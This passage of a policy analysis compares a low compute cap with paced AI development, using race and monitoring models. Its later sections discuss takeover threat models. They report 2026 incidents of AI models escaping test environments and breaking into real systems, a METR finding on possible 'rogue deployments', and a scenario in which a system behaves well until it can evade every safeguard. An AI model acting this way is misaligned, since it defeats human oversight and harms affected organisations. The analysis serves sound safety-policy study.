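The MIRI agreement would reduce this problem by restricting chip production and research as well as training. A low cap would also remove much of the reason to buy new chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some support for the idea that slower growth in computing power also slows the improvement of methods. In its model, researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods, and if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. But the model assumes that AI cannot greatly improve its own methods without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

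*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives a less favourable result. It looks at how much computing power researchers needed to develop a list of past innovations. Most caps would have allowed enough of these innovations that caps alone would be unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. Limits on chips can therefore shrink the build-up of hardware, but preventing a build-up of methods would also require the much more intrusive ban on research.

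Supporters of a cap also answer that governments able to enforce a halt can restart gradually. They could raise the cap tenfold a year, for example, and test each new generation of models before allowing the next. It would then take three years to go from 10^24 FLOP to 10^27, however many chips had built up. This is a good answer only if the halt ends by agreement. The AI Futures Project worries about the agreement collapsing, and compares unused computing power to "dry tinder". Its plan for an international pause therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to the chips that is meant to discourage either side from leaving.

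Growing stocks of chips could also cause the collapse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind, where either might cheat. At first the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, so the leader would have time to discover the cheating and respond. If computing power kept doubling every six months, the rival would need less than six months by the end of the second year. The two countries would have to monitor each other more closely, and after about 19 months the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefits of cooperating.

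In the same example, halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also do an agreed amount of verified safety research, cooperation is worth more to them and lasts about 25 months. These figures depend on what Gan assumes the agreement is worth to each country, so they are only illustrative. But in the model, growth in computing power shortens the warning, which is a good reason for supporters of a long halt to limit chips too.

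### Whether the MIRI agreement has an exit

A gradual restart also requires someone to decide when it should begin. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development can proceed safely. They present their agreement as a way to put into practice a public statement from late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

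Critics say this aim is not an exit plan because it does not specify what evidence would be enough. They also think the agreement makes such evidence harder to find. If researchers can learn how to control stronger systems only by working with them, a ban on those systems could prevent the discovery that would justify lifting it. Some critics have run war games of long halts and found that the agreements often broke down before anyone reached a solution.

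Supporters reply that the agreement prepares for a long halt without requiring one. It creates a body that can raise the thresholds, whose members will know more about AI safety than anyone writing a treaty today. If safety researchers needed a large experiment, they could ask for permission and explain why nothing smaller would do. Supporters see little value in writing detailed rules now for ending a halt on systems that nobody yet understands.

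The agreement allows the cap to be lifted, but that is a political decision with no fixed test. The United States and China each have a veto, so either could keep the cap in place, perhaps because it feared that the other would gain more from a restart. Bostrom suggests that a halt could also continue indefinitely if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, since waiting may suit both them and their successors.

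Some supporters have a very long wait in mind. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually and suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. If that means waiting for engineered children to grow up, it would take at least two decades. By then the overhang would be enormous unless the limits on chips and research had worked.

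Pacing also needs a safety test. A risk ceiling works only if assessors can tell a 1% monthly risk from a 10% one, and the AI Futures Project concedes that existing outside assessments do not include such numbers. If nobody can judge whether an advanced system is safe, a cap may never be lifted, while pacing may let developers go ahead on a bad estimate.

### Gan's risk ceiling and deadline

Gan models what pacing might achieve if a rival limits the time available. The model covers the period between the point when AI can fully automate software engineering and the point when it surpasses the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. The government promises to keep the risk in any month below a ceiling of about 5%, shared between three companies, and to delay no stage of development by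 more than 12 months. The 12-month limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

The monthly danger is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the strongest model, and F′ is the speed of progress. Keeping a model of capability F in use for a month carries a danger of h(F), and moving to a stronger one carries a danger of k(F) for each unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of 0.69 in S halves both dangers.

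Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model in use would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. The company therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as in Gan's central assumption.

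Gan proposes that the company use all its computing power for safety research for one year and build no stronger models during that time. Its computing power quadruples during the year, so it can then repeat the full-speed development path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years |
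|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | none |
| Learn for a year, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest policy of this kind that keeps both promises | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13% loss looks small because AI services are worth far more in the later years, after the company has returned to normal. Customers lose all the value of the first two years. Under the policy with the smallest loss, the company learns for only seven and a half months, and customers lose about half of that value.

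These figures follow from a set of judgments and are not forecasts. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the 12 months all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the same group's guess that a risk ceiling could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Other people put the danger much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best human experts, perhaps because a system still under control could help make its successors safe. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger would object that the model leaves it out.

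If safety research is less productive than assumed, the ceiling quickly becomes incompatible with the deadline. A company that obeyed the ceiling would finish 25 months late at half the assumed productivity and 52 months late at a quarter. The rival would have overtaken it long before then.

If safety research achieves nothing, some forms of pacing make things worse because people spend longer with dangerous systems. Reserving computing power for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and making researchers use older models raises it by about 17. A one-year pause at the very beginning lowers it by almost 5 points, because the extra chips that build up let the company pass through the most dangerous levels faster. This holds only if moving twice as fast is at most twice as dangerous per month. If sudden jumps are worse than that, as people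 who worry about an overhang believe, the benefit could disappear.

Gan's results also cast doubt on the idea that a late pause is always best. In his main scenario, a one-year pause at the start of the 18 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and starting later never lowers it further. After about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research raises the risk, because the existing system is already so dangerous and there is little development left to protect. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve and much of the early knowledge stops being useful. When Gan assumes both, the best time to start is month 9, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 3 percentage points more than starting at once.

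This supports stopping before the final rush, but it supports a low cap today less strongly, because even the earliest pause in the model begins when AI can automate software engineering. By then, researchers would have systems far more useful for safety work than the models that existed when MIRI wrote its agreement.

### What pacing and a low cap each give up

Pacing deprives customers of some services for a while and delays stronger models by perhaps a year or two, but the new medicines and scientific results that depend on those models still arrive. A low cap could leave today's services almost unaffected, but the losses it causes grow each year and include the help stronger models would have given with safety research.

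The main weakness of pacing by one country is that the year or so before a rival catches up may be too short if safety turns out to be hard. An international agreement could provide years or even decades, but it would need much of the same monitoring as the MIRI agreement. Once governments had such an agreement, the remaining choice would be whether to wait with the models that already exist or continue carefully to stronger ones and wait there.

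The choice between pacing and a cap depends on whether an AI system can be strong enough to help solve the hardest safety problems and still weak enough for people to control. Many supporters of pacing think it can, and would use such systems to do years of safety work in months. Many supporters of a cap expect any system that capable to be too dangerous to trust, since it could deceive the researchers who relied on it. Existing models already speed up some safety research, which is a point in favour of pacing, but nobody has yet used one to solve the hardest problems. If the supporters of a cap are right, developers who chose pacing would be better prepared when they reached a dangerous system, but would have no way to check its work.

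## Which objections remain if takeover could be sudden?

Supporters of a low cap assume that any AI system past some unknown danger point could suddenly take over, whoever built it. If they are right, a builder might still keep control of such a system, but people can't count on seeing the danger in time, and an ally's system could be as deadly as an enemy's. The two main objections to a cap usually rest on the more optimistic assumption that whoever builds the strongest AI will control it.

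### What a state gains by building first

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two writers who raise the objection about leadership. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that in a tight race any arms control around superintelligence "seems extremely unstable". Hunter Ash points out that a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but not once a rival has switched on a working superintelligence. He concludes that states would keep to a halt only if they put the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

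A payoff table shows when a halt can last. As in the earlier model of a race, coming first is worth 1 to a state, coming second 0.4, a joint halt 0.7 and a takeover 0. If only one state builds, it always comes first. If both build, each is equally likely to come first. The first number in each pair is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| What the states do | 10% risk that the builder loses control | 90% risk |
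|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| A builds, B halts | 0.90, 0.36 | 0.10, 0.04 |
| A halts, B builds | 0.36, 0.90 | 0.04, 0.10 |
| Both build | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.07, 0.07 |

When the risk is 10%, each state does better by building, whether or not the other builds, so both build and end up worse off than under a joint halt. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics have in mind. When the risk is 90%, a state whose rival has halted would get 0.10 by building and 0.70 by halting too. Halting becomes the better response to a rival's halt once the risk passes 30%, which is the gap between the value of winning and the value of a joint halt.

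That threshold does not depend on how bad it is to come second. A government that fears coming second has a strong reason to join a race that a rival has started, but no extra reason to start one.

The post reaches the same result on a different scale. If a takeover is k times as bad as winning is good, a halt is stable once the risk exceeds 1/(1 + k). The post calls a k of 9 conservative, which gives a threshold of 10%, and a k of 99 plausible, which gives 1%. A commenter replied that for a leader who would otherwise die of old age, winning could mean living almost forever. If that made k equal to 1, the threshold would be 50%, close to where Ash put it.

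Even a stable halt can fall apart through fear. In the last two rows of the table, a state that expects its rival to build does slightly better by building too, even at a 90% risk. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, find the same thing in a model where each country chooses between normal and accelerated development. Accelerating is the better choice against a cautious rival when

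(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Here A is the value of finishing first, B is the value of finishing second, x is the chance that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one, and c is the harm that acceleration does to both. If A is 1, B is 0.4 and x is 0.2, the left side is 0.18, so mutual caution is stable when c is greater than 0.18. But each country still accelerates if it expects the other to, which is why the RAND report emphasizes verification so heavily.

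This fear is reasonable only if a second racer adds little danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. But if any system past the danger point could take over, two such systems are worse than one. Suppose each has an independent risk p of taking over. In the table's terms, joining the race is then worth 0.7 × (1 − p)² and staying out is worth 0.4 × (1 − p). Staying out is better once p exceeds about 43%, so above that level a state should halt even if its rival does not.

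Rivals are rarely level, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a gap between them. In its model, a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and one that pauses has none. C is the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning. In a winner-takes-all race between level rivals, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, two outcomes are stable, both racing or both pausing, and above 8.9 each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state is so far ahead that it would win 88% of the time on equal terms, there is also a range of C, from about 1.4 to 3.6, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

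This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the leader is the hardest to persuade, but a state that "pauses" in this model can still finish first. In effect it keeps developing with full precautions, and a strong leader can do that and stay ahead. A low cap would freeze new models on both sides, so the leader would give up the prize as well as some speed. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and American leaders sounded much less worried in the autumn of 2026.

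### How a race erodes precautions

If no halt is possible, states can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds first, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

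Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also causes more disasters in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. These effects balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. The next table sets μ at 1, so that dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in skill.

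| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Politicians who describe second place as ruin are arguing for an enmity near 1, which in the model is linked to greater danger for everyone, including their own country. The teams also do worst when they know something about their skill, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

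That last result applies only to an open race, so it isn't an argument against inspections under a halt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop in response to each other. In their model, danger begins when the stronger firm's AI moves ahead of a safety level that rises steadily. Secrecy makes restraint harder to keep, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while before releasing a model can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Publishing everyone's progress could therefore make a race more reckless, but it would help to maintain a halt.

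The two economists also find that self-interest alone can sometimes slow a race. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms always race. At a middling risk they may either race or pace themselves, and at a high risk only pacing is stable. Starting level with safety, both firms gain from pacing if the yearly risk from racing is at least

(1 − g) × (α − β)

where α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed. If racing would raise profits by 10% a year and safety advanced at half of top speed, a risk of 5% a year would be enough. The firms in this model care only about their own lost profits. Any concern for the rest of humanity would lower the figure.

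### One builder outside the halt

If takeover could be sudden, every government could sincerely prefer a halt and still lose everything to a single builder that did not. If ten states and firms stay outside the agreement, and each has a 5% chance of passing the danger point during the halt, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. The builder that goes ahead will probably be the one least worried about the danger, so its view matters more than the average view.

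If takeover could be sudden, the objection about leadership returns in another form. A member of the agreement may have no wish to win a race but still prefer to take the risk itself than leave it to someone careless. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. The United States considers Chinese domination as bad as a takeover. A state that cares only about its own survival would then build superintelligence.

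The same reasoning can apply to a state that fears only a takeover. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance of passing the danger point and, if they do, a 90% chance of losing control, for a total risk of 45%. A government that puts its own risk at 20% would do better to break the halt, if its system could then stop everyone else's. If its own risk were also 90%, it should stay in. The temptation to leave therefore depends on a government believing that its engineers are much better at keeping control than the outsiders' are, which governments tend to believe. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project elsewhere against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

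A halt that doesn't cover every developer still has some value. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from five hostile teams to two that know each other's skill cuts the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%, and a team with no competitors has no reason to skimp on safety. A lone outsider with the great powers years behind it would have time to be careful, if it knew how. But if takeover could be sudden, the outsider might not realize that it needed to be careful.

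### Which lost benefits still count

Some of the benefits critics hope for, probably including Bostrom's 1,400-year lives and economic growth of 30% a year, would come from systems past the danger point. Those benefits count only in proportion to the chance that somebody keeps control of the systems. If builders keep control one time in ten, only a tenth of such a benefit counts, and it has to be weighed against a 90% chance of losing everything.

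Banning the models in the safety margin is a pure loss, and the possibility of a sudden takeover doesn't reduce that loss. How much of it is worth accepting depends on where the danger point might be.

Suppose, for illustration, that the danger point is equally likely to lie in any of the six tenfold steps between 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP, and that somebody will train a model right up to whatever cap exists. Suppose also that a system past the danger point kills everyone, and that the average person loses 40 years of life as a result. Each tenfold rise in the cap then adds one-sixth to the chance of takeover and takes away 40/6, or about 6.7, expected years of life per person. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^26 takes away about 13.3 years. If there is a 50% chance that developers outside the agreement would pass the danger point anyway, the cap can prevent only half of the loss, and each tenfold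 rise takes away about 3.3 years.

In general, the cost of a tenfold rise is

40 × k × t × (1 − o) × (1 − w)

where k is the chance that the danger point lies in that tenfold step, t is the chance that a system past it takes over, o is the chance that outsiders get there anyway, and w is the chance of a warning that governments act on in time.

| Assumptions | Expected years lost per person for each tenfold rise |
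|---|---|
| As in the example | 6.7 |
| Outsiders get there anyway half the time | 3.3 |
| Builders keep control half the time | 3.3 |
| An 80% chance of a warning that governments act on | 1.3 |
| All three of these changes | 0.3 |
| Danger point equally likely anywhere from 10^24 to 10^36 | 3.3 |
| Danger point certainly above 10^27, up to 10^30 | none below 10^27, then 13.3 |

For comparison, suppose a tenfold rise allowed models that prevented every death on Earth for ten years, and each person saved lived another 40 years. At present death rates, that is 620 million people, and the gain averages 3.1 years across the eight billion alive. If the models prevented a tenth of deaths, the gain would be 0.3 years. They would also improve life in other ways, and making each of the ten years 10% better would be worth another year per person, for a total of 1.3 years. The lower cap is clearly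 better on the first line of the table, but with all three changes the critics are right by a wide margin.

An even better reply from critics is that developers have already trained models with nearly 10^27 FLOP, and none has taken over. If this rules out a danger point below 10^27, the last line of the table applies. The first three tenfold rises above MIRI's cap would then add no takeover risk, and the best cap would be at the present frontier.

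But those runs used today's methods, and a low cap is partly a safeguard against better ones. The ban on research guards against the same thing, so the more confident someone is in the ban, the higher the cap they can accept. The MIRI agreement includes both because its drafters do not fully trust either. A critic could fairly object that people then lose both models and research to guard against a single risk.

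Uncertainty about where the danger lies supports a low cap, but it also makes restraint harder to maintain, because each state has a reason to think it can safely exceed the cap once. In the example, a run ten times larger than the largest so far has a 17% chance of crossing the danger point, well below the 30% at which a halt becomes the better choice in the payoff table. Doubling the largest run carries a 5% chance. A government that thought one more step would win the race might take it, and then reason the same way about the next. Two tenfold steps carry a 33% chance, and twenty doublings would cross the whole range.

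### Whether the models left in use are safe

People would keep the AI they already have, which is the best answer to the objection about lost benefits. But keeping it is acceptable only if existing models are below the danger point. MIRI wrote in 2025 that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", but frontier models have become more capable since then.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case from August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately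 given it internet access. A fourth break-in from Anthropic's own tests came to light in September.

In these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models, and in Anthropic's own four cases they had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. The incidents show that models will sometimes do serious harm in pursuit of a task, but not that a model could hold on to power against people trying to shut it down.

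METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more relevant to that question. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. Such a group would be far from controlling humanity, but a stronger system might start from this kind of foothold.

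Existing models could also be dangerous by speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

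The existing models therefore look safe to keep if the only concern is direct takeover, but much less safe if people can use them as research tools. Scher and colleagues write that once a trained model can cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people use models as well as how they train them.

If takeover could be sudden, the lost benefits would grow. The mildest limit would bar the use of models for AI research but still let doctors and mathematicians use them. But a model that writes software for a hospital can also write training code, so inspectors would need to see much of what people ask models to do. A stricter rule could limit how many agents run at once, which would end projects like the enzyme search that used about 950 agents. The strictest rule would withdraw the strongest models, and people who now depend on them would lose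 benefits they already have.

Halting development does not make a dangerous model safe, either. In the game Fudenberg and Koh study, models that have moved ahead of safety remain a risk during a pause until safety catches up. If the models were ahead by one year of full-speed progress and safety advanced at half that speed, catching up would take two years. At a steady risk of 5% a year, the chance of disaster during those two years would be about 10%.

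Delay therefore hurts both sides. A cap in late 2025 would have left people free to use models that few experts feared. A cap that starts now might need to limit use from the first day, and one that starts in 2028 almost certainly would if progress continues at its current speed.

### Would there be a warning?

Critics can reject the premise that takeover could be sudden. They expect AI to become dangerous gradually, with many accidents along the way, so that governments can tighten the rules as evidence comes in. If they are right, a cap far below existing models would give up large benefits to guard against a sudden takeover that would not happen.

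The events of 2026 give them some support. The models that broke into outside systems caused little damage, and companies disclosed the cases and invited outside investigators. Amodei foresees damage that grows in stages. He fears a hijacking of the internet that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, with worse to follow if AI keeps getting stronger without better safeguards. The hijacking would be a disaster, but people would survive it and learn from it. Even the year's most famous leap in AI capability was modest. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put its skill at exploiting software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend. A jump of that size is a surprise, but governments could plausibly keep up with a few of them.

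Supporters of a cap answer that a warning helps only if somebody notices it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search for break-ins scanned 141,000 test transcripts and missed a fourth case, though the evidence was already in the company's records. The company then widened the search to 481 million and found no more.

Another example is Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which the company argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Six months later, METR reported such a speed-up at Anthropic. An outside reviewer caught the problem, which supports the critics, but nobody slowed down as a result.

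Faster research also shortens any warning. If the first serious accident would have come two years before the danger point, doubling the speed of research would cut that to one year, which is less time than the MIRI agreement would take to negotiate and set up. A takeover could be sudden even if abilities grew smoothly. If a system had to evade ten safeguards to take over, a small improvement could take it from evading nine, and failing, to evading all ten. A system clever enough to see this would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so there might be no failed attempts to learn from. Nobody has observed a model doing this on the scale of a takeover, and critics can reasonably object that, under this theory, good behaviour counts as a bad sign.

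Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if its abilities jumped very quickly. If they grew slowly, rivals would see the advantage coming and stay roughly level by copying the methods or sabotaging the project. If they are right, critics who expect gradual progress to leave time to react cannot consistently warn that losing the lead means permanent defeat. Critics who expect a rapid jump can give that warning, but such a jump is also when control is most likely to fail, because safety methods would have to work on a system far stronger than any researchers had tested.

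The argument is good but not conclusive. Progress might be slow enough for the leading laboratory to notice trouble and still fast enough for a one-year lead to decide a war. A critic who relies on this possibility needs progress to fall within a fairly narrow range of speeds. Katzke and Futerman themselves allow that a leader could pull away gradually, though they think it unlikely.

The worked example shows roughly how confident in warnings a critic needs to be. If raising the cap tenfold from 10^24 would bring benefits worth 1.3 years per person over a decade, the increase is worthwhile only if the chance of a warning that governments act on is above about 80%. If there is a 50% chance that outsiders would pass the danger point anyway, 60% is enough. Both thresholds include the chance that governments respond, and so far the warnings of 2026 have led to a channel for talks between the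 United States and China but no limit on training in either country.
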